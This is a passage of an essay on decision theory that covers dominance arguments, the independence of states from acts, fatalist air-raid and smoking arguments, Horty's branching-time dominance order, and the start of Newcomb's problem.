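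In everyday cases the causal knowledge may be easy to get. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a woman who would rather avoid Bob is choosing between two parties. Bob wants to go wherever she goes, and has an even chance of finding out where that is. If he doesn't find out, he picks a party at random. Whether Bob is at party A depends on her choice, but she can instead use three states that don't depend on it: Bob finds out (probability 0.5), he doesn't and picks A (0.25), or he doesn't and picks B (0.25). She knows how Bob will decide, so she needs no special theory of causation to draw the table.

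### Whether Savage's theory can state its own requirement

Briggs notes that if independence is a matter of probability, Savage's theory has no good way to express the rule that states must be independent of acts, because the theory assigns probabilities only to sets of states, not to acts. The person drawing the table therefore has to apply the rule from outside the theory.

An agent's preferences don't always reveal whether her states are suitable. Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that preferences generally violate Savage's axioms if the probabilities of the states vary with the act and the utilities don't. Economists study choices that affect the probabilities of the states under the name of moral hazard, for instance when a manager's effort affects how likely a company is to make a large profit. But effort is also unpleasant, so the utilities may vary with the act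 too, and the two effects can cancel out, leaving preferences that satisfy the axioms.

In one of Baccelli's examples, an agent values an act that pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on the state, exactly as much as 25 for certain. She may value the payoffs at face value and give the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. She may instead value each payoff by its square root and, for this act, give the states probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. Her preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms in both cases, so they don't show whether she thinks her act affects the states. The reason for choosing a partition has to come from what she knows about the world.

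Savage's theory also fits badly with the redrawn table because it assumes that the agent has preferences among all the functions that assign an outcome to each state. With three states and four outcomes there are 4³ = 64 such functions, and the woman can choose only two of them. One of the others is "smoke and stay healthy in every column", which includes the column where she gets cancer whatever she does. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Savage's framework for requiring agents to rank such clearly impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it assigns no value to a contradiction.

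These are objections to Savage's general theory of preference, and they don't affect the comparison between 82 and 88.2. Skyrms defends the theory's advice, writing that it is right when the acts don't causally influence the states. For the smoker as described, such states are also evidentially independent of her choice, so Savage's method and Jeffrey's agree. They could disagree if a gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, because her decision to smoke would then be evidence about a state it didn't cause.

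## Air-raid precautions: fatalism and the logic of "either way"

The argument for disarmament and the smoker's argument are both stated without probabilities, although the replies to them depend on probabilities. Each is put in the form that logicians call reasoning by cases: one of two things is true, the same conclusion follows from each, so the conclusion is true. Mathematicians routinely rely on this form, so a bad dominance argument must either have a false premise or not really be reasoning by cases. Philosophers have tried to work out which, often by studying an argument about air raids.

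The philosopher Michael Dummett writes in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that a fatalist argument against taking precautions was very popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't, they are superfluous, so there is no point in taking any. People applied this even to single bombs, saying that a bomb that was going to kill a man had his number on it and that he needn't worry about the rest.

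The fatalist's claim that precautions are useless becomes a dominance argument for staying in bed if the shelter is also cold and crowded. Suppose, for illustration, that a night in the shelter lowers a Londoner's utility by 1 unit and that she values living 10,000 units more than dying. Staying in bed is then better by 1 whether she lives or dies. But if it raises her risk of death from 0.001 to 0.003, it also lowers her expected utility by 0.002 × 10,000 = 20. That outweighs the 1 unit she gains, so she should go to the shelter. This calculation doesn't identify the error in the fatalist's reasoning.

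### The Idle Argument

Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, identifies this reasoning with the ancient Greeks' "idle argument", which Cicero reports in *De Fato* (44 BC; Latin and English text on the Logic Museum website). If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The argument got its name because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

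Cicero notes that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It can begin from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true from all eternity or false from all eternity. Dummett's fatalist uses a version like this, so denying that fate exists isn't enough to answer him.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus couldn't have given that answer, because he believed that everything happens by fate. His reply, which Ferreira thinks Cicero may be quoting directly, distinguishes simple facts from complex ones. If it is fated that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In these cases the outcome and the means are fated together,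 or "condestinate" in the English translation. A patient's recovery and the doctor's visit can also be fated together.

This is close to the distinction between states that depend on the act and states that don't. Chrysippus accepts that some outcomes will happen whatever anyone does, and for those the Idle Argument would be right. He objects that the argument treats every outcome this way. But his examples are easier than the case he applies them to, because wrestling requires an opponent, while many patients recover without a doctor. To know that calling a doctor is worthwhile, the patient needs some reason to think it makes recovery more likely.

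Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, disliked this whole way of arguing and attacked fate directly. If everything happened through earlier causes, he argued, everything would be necessary and nothing would be in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. His argument is about free will and doesn't identify a faulty step in the Idle Argument.

### Looking for the faulty step

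The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals*, a paper from 1975, sets out Dummett's example in eight steps. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Either I will die in this raid or I won't.
2. Suppose I will.
3. Then if I take precautions, I will die.
4. So precautions are ineffective.
5. Suppose instead that I won't die.
6. Then if I take no precautions, I won't die.
7. So precautions are unnecessary.
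8. Therefore precautions are either ineffective or unnecessary, and so pointless.

Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think statements about an undecided future are not yet true or false. Dummett replies that the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "you will die in this raid" either will become true or will become false. The rest of the argument then works as before.

Dummett puts the fault between steps 6 and 7. He allows the fatalist to use "if" in a sense weak enough for step 6 to follow from step 5. One such sense is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. Suppose the Londoner goes to the shelter. Then "if I take no precautions, I won't die" and "if I take no precautions, I will die" are both true, because the first part of each is false. Step 6 can therefore be true even if the shelter saved her life, so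 it can't show that the shelter was unnecessary. In a stronger sense of "if", the two statements might exclude each other, but then step 6 would no longer follow from step 5.

Dummett was interested in this argument because people use a similar one about the past. A man hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his son was among them. Someone might tell him that his son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either hopeless or superfluous. Dummett points out that this argument differs from the fatalist's only in tense, so if one is fallacious, so is the other. Most people would say that the prayer can't affect who survived the sinking, while taking shelter can affect who survives an air raid. If they are right, it is because of what they believe about causes, not because of the form of the argument.

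### Stalnaker's answer

Stalnaker thinks Dummett's criticism is roughly correct but that it doesn't explain why the argument is persuasive. It would explain this only if English had two senses of "if" that people could confuse, and Stalnaker doubts that the argument depends on such a confusion. He proposes a single sense, in which "If A, then B" is true if B holds in the possible situation most like the actual one among those where A holds.

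Stalnaker also distinguishes a valid inference from a reasonable one. An inference is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. It is reasonable if anyone who accepts the premises, in a conversation where they would be appropriate, is committed to the conclusion. In his example, someone knows that the culprit is either the butler or the gardener, and infers that if it wasn't the butler, it was the gardener. This is convincing, but Stalnaker argues that it can't be valid. If it were, it would also be valid to infer from "the butler did it" that if he didn't, the gardener did. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* describes his solution as treating the inference as pragmatically acceptable though invalid.

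The steps about the air raid are reasonable in this sense. Suppose a woman has somehow come to accept that she will die tonight but hasn't yet decided whether to go to the shelter. She is considering only possibilities in which she dies, some in the shelter and some in bed, so she should conclude that the shelter won't help. But the step isn't valid, because if she dies in bed and the shelter would have saved her, it is true that she dies but false that she dies if she takes precautions.

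Reasoning by cases is safe when the argument within each case is valid. Stalnaker argues that it isn't safe when those arguments are only reasonable, because each conclusion is then acceptable only to someone who accepts the supposition it came from. The woman accepts that she will either live or die, but she doesn't accept either one on its own, so she isn't in a position to draw either conclusion.

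Someone who is certain that she will die, and who thinks she may or may not go to the shelter, must give death a probability of 1 on either choice. If she is certain that she will live, she must give it a probability of 0 on either choice. Each supposition therefore makes death independent of her choice. Without these suppositions, death is no longer independent of her choice, because its probability is 0.001 in the shelter and 0.003 in bed.

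Djordjevic (2020) offers a related solution, based on the difference between arguments that preserve truth and arguments that preserve validity. For example, the step from "p" to "necessarily p" preserves validity, because if "p" is a truth of logic, then so is "necessarily p". But the step does not preserve truth, because a sentence can be true without being necessary.

### Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary

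A more direct reply to the fatalist is that reasonable precautions always have a point, which is to reduce risk. They have a point even for survivors, because a survivor will usually think there is some chance that the precautions saved her. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, associates this reply with the philosophers A. J. Ayer and John Hospers.

With the numbers above, and assuming that the shelter never causes a death, 999 of every 1,000 people who shelter survive, and 2 of those survivors would have died in bed. The shelter made no difference to the other 997, but nobody can tell who they are when the siren sounds. Step 7 may well be true of most survivors if "unnecessary" means that they would have lived anyway. That doesn't make the precaution pointless, because a precaution can be well worth taking even if it turns out to make no difference.

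According to this reply, the fatalist's premises are false, so the rest of the argument doesn't need to be examined. Charlow accepts this reply for air raids but thinks a similar argument about smoking is harder to dismiss.

### Charlow's smoking argument

Charlow decided in 2013 that it would be best to quit smoking. He liked smoking enough to prefer it if he was going to get cancer anyway, and also if he wasn't, but avoiding cancer mattered much more to him. This is the same ranking as in the earlier smoking table, and it suggests the following argument:

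- If I'm going to get cancer, smoking is better than not smoking.
- If I'm not going to get cancer, smoking is better than not smoking.
- So whether I get cancer or not, smoking is better.
- So smoking is better.

The conclusion is false, but the first two lines sound true. A common test for a conditional, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to suppose its first part and then judge the second. Charlow prefers to smoke whether he supposes that he will get cancer or that he won't. The third line summarises the first two.

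The last step seems to use modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from "if p, then q" and p. Here p is "I will get cancer or I won't", which is certainly true. An earlier draft, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, has a one-sentence abstract: "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." Charlow calls the case a prima facie counterexample to the rule, meaning an apparent one that might be explained away.

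Stalnaker's answer doesn't obviously apply here, because it concerned conclusions drawn from suppositions, such as the step from "I will die" to "precautions are ineffective". Charlow says he read the first two lines directly from the columns of the table rather than deriving them in this way, so there is no invalid sub-argument to blame.

James Dreier, in a 2009 paper that Charlow discusses, blames modus ponens for the failure of fatalist arguments. He considers whether reasoning by cases could be at fault, but thinks it is not suspect in this context. Charlow replies that reasoning by cases is the rule philosophers usually suspect in such examples, so Dreier can't simply assume it is safe.

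### Are the premises true?

One can also keep modus ponens and deny the first two lines. On an account like Stalnaker's, the value of smoking depends on what would happen in the nearest situations where the person smokes. Smoking brings situations with cancer closer, so its possible results include some very bad ones, and smoking is not better than abstaining. Charlow credits John Cantwell with this analysis of what a similarity account implies.

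In *The Logic of Dominance Reasoning* (2006), Cantwell concludes that a dominance argument needs an extra assumption of independence if it uses indicative conditionals, such as "if I get cancer, I will be better off smoking". If it uses subjunctive conditionals, about what would happen if the agent acted differently, it needs no such assumption once its premises are true, but independence is important in arguing that they are true.

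The earlier example of the woman deciding whether to smoke shows why. Her risk of cancer was 0.20 if she smoked and 0.02 if she didn't, so nine in ten of the smokers like her who get cancer would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked. Those smokers are not better off than they would have been without smoking. They are only better off than non-smokers who get cancer. If the premises compare outcomes within a column, they are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, the conclusion follows but the first premise is unsupported.

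Charlow objects that an account of conditionals should be able to represent the sense in which the first two lines are true. People who understand English accept them when they look at the table, and it counts against a theory if it says that all these people are mistaken. Ayer and Hospers's reply could be extended to smoking by saying that it is always better to avoid the risk, and Charlow makes the same objection to that. This is a good objection to a theory of what conditionals mean, but it doesn't help the smoker. Even if his premises have a true reading, he still needs a true reading on which they support smoking.

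### What the "if" clause does

Many linguists follow Angelika Kratzer in treating an "if" clause as a restriction on another part of the sentence. "If I get cancer, it's better to smoke" then means that smoking is better among the possibilities where the speaker gets cancer. On this view the argument may not use modus ponens, because its third line makes a restricted comparison and its conclusion makes an unrestricted one.

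Charlow replies that people drop such restrictions all the time. Suppose a bag holds 40 big marbles, 30 of them red. Given that a marble drawn from the bag is big, it has a 75 percent chance of being red. Someone who learns that the marble is big can drop the restriction and conclude that it has a 75 percent chance of being red. In the smoking argument the restriction is to "cancer or no cancer", which excludes nothing, so it should be even easier to drop.

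Bledin gives a different explanation in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*. He argues that many sentences beginning with "whether or not" or "whatever" don't entail their main clause, even though they seem to assert it unconditionally. As Charlow presents the view, "whether or not I get cancer, smoking is better" commits someone to preferring smoking only once she has settled whether she will get cancer. Modus ponens remains valid, because merely raising the question doesn't supply the premise it needs.

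Bledin also has to explain why some arguments of this form succeed. For example, if the match will probably be cancelled if it rains, and will probably be cancelled if it doesn't, then it will probably be cancelled. He answers that a likelihood that holds in every case also holds overall, while a preference may not.

This contrast follows from the formulas for probability and expected utility. The probability that the match is cancelled is an average of its probabilities with rain and without, and if both are above one half, so is the average. Comparing smoking with abstaining involves two averages, one for each act, and these weight the columns differently if cancer is more probable given smoking.

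So preference in each case also carries over to preference overall when the states are independent of the act. Charlow makes this point against Bledin, whose account leaves too many good dominance arguments without logical support. For example, the smoker's reasoning would be good if smoking had no connection with cancer.

When an argument by cases is about likelihood, the cases mustn't overlap. In another of Charlow's examples, an urn contains 30 small red marbles, 30 small blue ones and 40 big ones that are half red and half blue. Most of the marbles with some red are big (40 of 70), and so are most of those with some blue (also 40 of 70). Since every marble has some red or some blue, arguing by cases would suggest that most of the marbles in the urn are big. Only 40 of the 100 are, and the argument goes wrong because it counts them twice.

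### Charlow's explanation

Charlow concludes that the smoking argument fails because it uses a badly formed table to represent the decision. He calls a table reasonable only if it meets Jeffrey's requirement of evidential independence. His logic covers only reasonable tables, so the requirement doesn't have to be a premise in the argument, and modus ponens holds for every table covered. A table with the columns "cancer" and "no cancer" isn't reasonable for someone who believes that smoking causes cancer, so the logic doesn't determine what follows from that table.

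He defends this restriction by comparing it with the rule that a person's probabilities must be coherent. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that a claim is true and 60 percent confident that it is false. She should be willing to pay 55 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and the same for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. Her confidence commits her to taking both bets, though she would rather take neither. Charlow thinks reasoning from the smoking table produces a similar conflict, because it commits the smoker to a preference for smoking that his other attitudes rule out.

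The comparison makes the smoker's table sound worse than it is. A person with those two levels of confidence has made a mistake, but Jeffrey's formula works with the columns "cancer" and "no cancer". Charlow says in a note that by a well-formed problem he just means one where dominance reasoning is well applied. The table is badly formed in that sense, but the smoker can still use it as long as he doesn't argue from dominance.

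### The miners

Reasoning by cases can also lead to bad decisions when the states are independent of the acts. The best-known example comes from a 2010 paper by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, who use it to challenge modus ponens. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and both shafts are flooding. A rescuer who doesn't know where they are can block one shaft or neither. The table gives the number of miners who survive.

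| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The miners are in either A or B, and in each case blocking a shaft is best, so it seems that blocking a shaft is best. But if the two locations are equally likely, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine for certain. To maximise the expected number of survivors, the rescuer should block a shaft only if she is more than 90 percent sure that the miners are in it.

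Her choice neither affects where the miners are nor gives her evidence about it. The argument still fails because "blocking a shaft" covers two different acts. Blocking A is best if the miners are in A and worst if they are in B, and the reverse is true of blocking B. No act dominates any other, so independence can't help the argument.

Charlow distinguishes two senses of "best". The best act can be what an adviser who knew all the relevant facts would recommend, and in that sense blocking a shaft is best. It can also be what the rescuer should do given what she knows. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard about someone lost in the woods without a map or compass. An informed adviser would tell her to walk towards her car, but since she doesn't know where it is, the sensible plan is to keep to a straight line or go downhill.

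The smoking argument fails in both senses. Smoking is a single act that the smoker can choose, unlike "block whichever shaft the miners are in". But an adviser who knew how the smoker's body would react to cigarettes might well tell him not to smoke.

### Whether the choice of diagnosis matters

All these cases except the miners depend on whether the act affects the states. Chrysippus says the outcome may be fated together with the means, and Ayer and Hospers say precautions reduce risk. Stalnaker's suppositions hold the outcome fixed while the choice remains open. Cantwell and Charlow both mention independence explicitly. Cantwell treats it as an assumption of the argument or a support for its premises, and Charlow treats it as a condition on the table.

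The disagreement matters for the theory of conditionals because some of these accounts preserve rules of inference that others reject. It can also affect how to answer someone who uses such an argument, for instance to claim that work on AI safety is pointless because AI will turn out either safe or unsafe. One can deny the premises, or accept them and ask why the conclusion follows. In both cases, the person making the argument will have to say whether the work changes the chance of a safe outcome.

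The diagnoses lead to the same choice as long as the act is a sign of a state only because the act helps to cause that state. To decide about the shelter, the Londoner needs to know how much safer it is than her bed, and she can consult the same casualty figures whichever theory of "if" she accepts.

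## Choosing without probabilities: Thomason and Horty's account

The Londoner deciding about the shelter can consult casualty figures, but someone making a plan often knows only what each act could lead to. In *Nondeterministic Action and Dominance*, Thomason and Horty (1996) looked for conditions under which such a person can still say that one act is better than another. A nondeterministic action can turn out in several ways, as most real actions can.

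Richmond Thomason and John Horty are philosophers who have also worked on logic for AI. Thomason wrote on *Thomason, Rich*, a web page listing his papers, that the paper develops a theory of action that can define certain counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. This allows a qualitative account of some arguments about utility. To compare two plans, the agent takes a way one plan could turn out and asks what would have happened if she had followed the other while everyone else acted as before. The smoker with cancer skips this step when he compares himself only with abstainers who get cancer.

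According to Thomason's page, the published version contains errors, including one in a theorem meant to show that the paper's dominance comparisons fit a quantitative decision theory. A corrected version later appeared online. Horty took the approach further in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Deontic logic is the logic of what people ought to do. The book's summary on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophical work, describes an analogy between acting in a world whose future is open and choosing under uncertainty.

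### The branching-time model

The model in Horty's book begins with moments, which are points in time at which more than one future is possible, so time branches forward from a moment like a tree. A history is one complete path through the tree, made up of a past and one of its possible futures. Many histories can pass through the same moment m, and H_m is the set of all of them.

Suppose a grower is deciding at six in the morning whether to sell her vegetables in the town square or in the market hall. In the model, going to the square is the set of histories through that moment in which she goes to the square. She can choose which set the actual history will belong to, but not which history in that set it will be, because the morning may turn out busy or slow wherever she goes. Her choices partition H_m, so every history through the moment belongs to exactly one of them. Two histories that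 belong to different choices never share a later moment.

Each history also has a value, for which her takings in pounds will do here.

The states are the choices that other people make at the same moment. At six o'clock the mayor, at home across town, is deciding whether to hold a parade that day. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) treats such choices as states because an agent can't influence what all the others choose, so she can regard their combined choices as a state of nature. Three other people with two options each would produce eight states. The grower has only the mayor to consider, so there are two.

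| | Parade | No parade |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 60 or 80 | 30 or 40 |
| Hall | 40 or 50 | 10 or 20 |

Unlike the cells in earlier tables, each of these holds two histories, one for a slow morning and one for a busy one.

### Horty's dominance order

Let K and K′ be two choices. For each state S, the cell K ∩ S contains the histories that belong to both K and S. K′ is at least as good as K if, within every state S, every history in K′ ∩ S has a value at least as high as every history in K ∩ S. K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K and K is not at least as good as K′. If every cell held a single history, this would be ordinary weak dominance. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) states the order in this form.

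The square dominates the hall. With a parade, the worst she can do in the square is 60 and the best she can do in the hall is 50. Without one, the figures are 30 and 20. A slow morning in the square without a parade brings in less than a busy one in the hall with a parade, but this doesn't affect dominance because the order relates only histories in the same column. In the terms used for disarmament, the square superdominates the hall within each column, though not overall.

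Every history in one cell has to be compared with every history in the other because her choice may well affect what happens within a state. Going to the square might, for instance, make a slow morning much more likely. The model has no probabilities, so it has to allow for any such effect. If there is a parade, her average takings can't be below 60 in the square or above 50 in the hall, however likely a slow morning is in either place. The same argument works in the other column. So if the parade is equally probable whichever she chooses, the square has the higher expected takings, and she needs no other assumption about the probabilities.

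The comparison is also very demanding. If a busy morning in the hall during a parade brought in 65 instead of 50, the square would no longer dominate, because 65 is more than 60. This would be true even if busy and slow mornings were equally likely, which would make a parade day worth 70 on average in the square and 52.50 in the hall.

### A state that the agent influences

The disarmament example shows why the agent's choice must not influence the states. Suppose first that one nation chooses whether to disarm at the same moment as a rival decides whether to attack, and neither knows the other's choice. The rival's two options are the states, and disarming dominates.

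Now suppose the rival waits to see what the first nation does. The diagram starts from a single point and branches into arming and disarming, and each branch forks again where the rival decides whether to attack, giving four histories. With the earlier utilities, war and peace are worth 0 and 80 on the arming branch, and 20 and 100 on the disarming branch. The rival doesn't choose at the first moment, so there is only one state, and it contains all four histories. For disarming to dominate, each of its histories would have to be at least as good as each arming history. Disarming fails this test because war after disarming is worth 20 and peace after arming is worth 80, and arming fails the corresponding test because war after arming is worth 0.

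The false verdict comes from grouping the two histories with war in one column and the two with peace in another. Disarming is better in each column, as the advocate of disarmament argued. But the two wars result from different decisions by the rival, one made when the first nation is armed and the other when it is disarmed. The first nation's choice determines which decision the rival faces, so it can affect how likely war is.

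When there is only one state, Horty's order becomes superdominance, which holds however the rival reacts.

### What the independence condition secures

The model also has a condition called independence of agents. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains that under this condition, one agent's action doesn't prevent any other agent from choosing any of the actions available at the same moment. Formally, if we pick one choice for each agent, at least one history belongs to all of those choices. The grower's table meets the condition because none of its four cells is empty.

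An extreme version of the disarmament example shows why the independence condition is needed. Suppose the rival is certain to attack a disarmed nation and certain not to attack an armed one. There are then only two histories, armed peace worth 80 and disarmed war worth 20, so arming is plainly better. But if war and peace are the columns, two of the four cells are empty. Any claim about every history in an empty cell is trivially true, so each act counts as at least as good as the other in both columns, and the two acts come out equally good. The independence condition prevents this result by excluding the table.

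However, the condition excludes only acts that make a state impossible, and an act can make a state much more or less likely without doing that. For example, smokers and abstainers can each get cancer or avoid it. If someone modelled cancer as a choice that nature makes at the moment the woman decides whether to smoke, all four cells would contain histories, and the formal condition would be satisfied. Smoking would then dominate, which is the wrong result.

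The rule that states are choices other agents make at the same moment blocks this argument. Cancer develops years later, so it isn't a state. The mayor's decision is a state, and it can't be a response to the grower's because he makes it across town at the same time.

A drawback of the rule is that many things an agent can't influence are nobody's choice. If the parade depended on the weather instead of the mayor, the grower would have a single state, and the square would no longer dominate because 30 is less than 50. Yet she can't influence the weather any more than she can influence the mayor. The obvious remedy is to add nature as another agent, but then someone has to judge which parts of nature her choice can't affect. Savage's followers need the same causal judgment to find suitable columns.

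Thomason (2007), in *Conditionals and Action Logics*, suggests how to make such judgments explicit. He uses a problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked what makes it true that a match would have lit if someone had struck it. Thomason describes a small world with two dry matches and some oxygen, and writes rules for what striking each match changes. Everything else stays as it was. So if someone struck the first match, it would light and the second would still be dry and unlit.

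He also lists ways these rules could be wrong. For example, one lit match may set off the other, so a better model would have to record how close together they are. The claim that striking one match does not affect the other is therefore only as reliable as the list of facts in the model, and so is the claim that an agent's choice does not affect the states.

### The gambling case

Horty's gambling case shows how little guidance the theory gives when the outcomes of different choices overlap. An agent with five dollars can bet the money or keep it. If she bets, she ends up with either ten dollars or nothing. Nobody else is choosing anything, so there is one state. Winning is better than keeping the money and losing is worse, so neither choice dominates. Using separate states for a winning and a losing bet makes no difference, because gambling is better in one and worse in the other.

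Horty uses the order to define what an agent ought to do. When she has a finite number of choices, she ought to bring something about if every undominated choice guarantees it. Here both choices are undominated. One guarantees that she gambles and the other that she doesn't, so it is neither true that she ought to gamble nor true that she ought to refrain.

Another approach, described in the Ruhr University Bochum lecture notes *Session 10*, singles out the ideal histories at a moment to say what ought to be the case. If the only ideal history is the one in which the agent wins ten dollars, then it ought to be the case that she gambles, since she gambles in that history. But this is a poor reason to tell her to gamble, because her chance of winning might be one in a thousand. In *Agency and obligation*, another paper from 1996, Horty concludes that the dominance analysis is better than one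 that equates what an agent ought to do with what it ought to be the case that she does.

The theory avoids the bad advice, but it also fails to recommend some good gambles. If the agent cares only about her expected winnings, she should gamble when her chance of winning is above one half. Horty's order leaves the two choices unranked even if that chance is 99 percent or the prize is a million dollars, as long as she could still lose her five dollars.

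By the same definition, gambling isn't at least as good as itself, since losing is worse than winning. "At least as good" here means "certain to turn out at least as well", and someone who gambles twice can't be certain that the second bet will turn out at least as well as the first.

### Adding knowledge and trust

A small change to the gamble causes a different problem. Suppose a friend has already put a coin under a cup, heads up. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or keep her five dollars. A correct bet leaves her with ten dollars and a wrong one with nothing. Every history through this moment has the coin lying heads up, so betting on heads is certain to leave her with ten dollars and dominates the alternatives. According to the theory, she ought to bet on heads, but she can't use this advice because she can't see the coin. If the friend had put the coin down at the same moment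 as she placed her bet, there would have been two states and no dominance.

Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit raised puzzles of this kind about what agents know. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) responds by separating what would be best given the facts from what the agent ought to do given her knowledge. For the second kind of ought, *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* requires a dominating choice to do at least as well as the alternative in every state at every moment the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. When the coin under the cup is heads, she can't tell that moment from one where it is tails and betting on heads would leave her with nothing. So betting on heads no longer dominates keeping the money.

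This is the difference between the adviser who knows where the trapped miners are and the rescuer who doesn't. The subjective order correctly no longer requires the rescuer to block the shaft the miners are in. But it doesn't require her to leave both shafts open either, because saving nine for certain doesn't dominate a gamble between saving ten and saving none. The theory would need probabilities or some rule about risk to recommend leaving both open.

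Logicians also disagree about how to build knowledge into the model. Horty uses action types, so that "betting on heads" is the same type of action whichever way up the coin is. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, instead apply the order directly to the actions an agent can knowingly perform. Some of these logics give each history two values, one for the objective ought and one for the subjective, which helps to prove that their axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula follows from them. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* concedes that using two values has no philosophical basis and adds that the puzzles can be solved without it.

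Trusting other people can also make an option dominant when it wasn't before. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, are packing separately for a camping trip. Ann can bring a tent or a tarpaulin, and Bob can bring the tent poles or forget them.

| | Bob brings the poles | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann brings the tent | 10 | 0 |
| Ann brings the tarpaulin | 5 | 1 |

Neither of Ann's choices dominates. But Bob, who also wants the trip to go well, does better by bringing the poles whatever Ann packs. If she trusts him not to make a dominated choice, she can remove the second column, and then she should bring the tent. Bentzen's *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (2011) generalises Horty's account using a related idea from game theory, and includes cases where Ann would also have to trust that Bob trusts her. Bentzen finds that trust helps in some situations but not in others.

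Horty's book extends the theory to choices over time. According to PhilPeople, it defines dominance for strategies, which specify an action for each moment the agent may reach.

Other researchers have applied the theory to machines. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* represents each agent as an automaton, a device with a fixed set of conditions and actions that move it from one condition to another. It then combines the automata into one model of the whole system. The model contains every combination of the agents' actions, so it always meets the formal independence condition. An engineer would still have to check whether one machine's action makes another's more likely.

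### Influence by degrees, and evidence without influence

Like other dominance arguments, Horty's order needs only a ranking of outcomes, which is much less than Jeffrey's formula requires. In the 1996 theory, the agent can even leave some outcomes uncompared.

But without numbers the theory can't represent degrees of influence. The diagram in which the rival waits looks the same whether disarming raises the probability of war by 1 percentage point or by 40. Disarming is better by 19.2 in the first case and worse by 12 in the second according to Jeffrey's formula, while neither act dominates in either case under Horty's order. Some later versions of the logic reintroduce probabilities to represent what agents believe.

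The theory also can't represent an act that is a sign of a state without influencing it. Suppose that warm nights incline the grower towards the cool hall and put the mayor in the mood for a parade, though neither of them notices the cause. She has seen only the pattern: he holds a parade on 90 percent of the days when she goes to the hall and on 10 percent of the days when she goes to the square. If busy and slow mornings are equally likely, then

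V(square) = 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 35 = 38.5

V(hall) = 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 15 = 42.

Jeffrey's formula now gives the hall the higher value. Horty's order, like causal decision theory, still ranks the square first, because the mayor's decision doesn't depend on the grower's and the square is better whatever he decides. The grower can defend the square by saying that going to the hall won't bring about a parade. A follower of Jeffrey can reply that on the days she goes to the hall, she usually gets one. Some people accept the grower's argument but not the general principle behind it, that an agent should always take an act that dominates across states she can't influence. Spencer and Wells reject this principle in *Why Take Both Boxes?* and offer counterexamples.

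## Newcomb's problem: causal or evidential independence

Whatever the mayor did, the grower was better off selling in the square, but going there was also a sign that the mayor wouldn't hold a parade. Newcomb's problem has the same structure with much larger sums. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969.

A woman is shown two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. She knows all this, and also that the predictor is right about 99 percent of the people who take one box and 99 percent of those who take two.

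| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If she values only the money, at one unit per dollar, taking both is better by 1,000 in each column and so strictly dominates. But Jeffrey's formula favors taking one, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

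V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

In the short formula d − Δg, the advantage d is 1,000 and the gap g is 1,000,000. The shift Δ is 0.98, because the box is empty for 99 percent of those who take both boxes and 1 percent of those who take one. V would favor taking one box even if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss. With a reliability of R, taking one box is worth R × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000, so V favors one box whenever R is above 0.5005.

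The arithmetic is the same as for disarmament, where it was a good reason to reject the dominance argument. It is less convincing here because taking both boxes can't empty the opaque one. The contents are causally but not evidentially independent of her choice, so Jeffrey's premise is false while the corresponding premise about causes is true.

According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but people divided almost evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey, 39.0 percent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

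### Whether the predictor is right

One could instead let the states be that the predictor is right and that the predictor is wrong.

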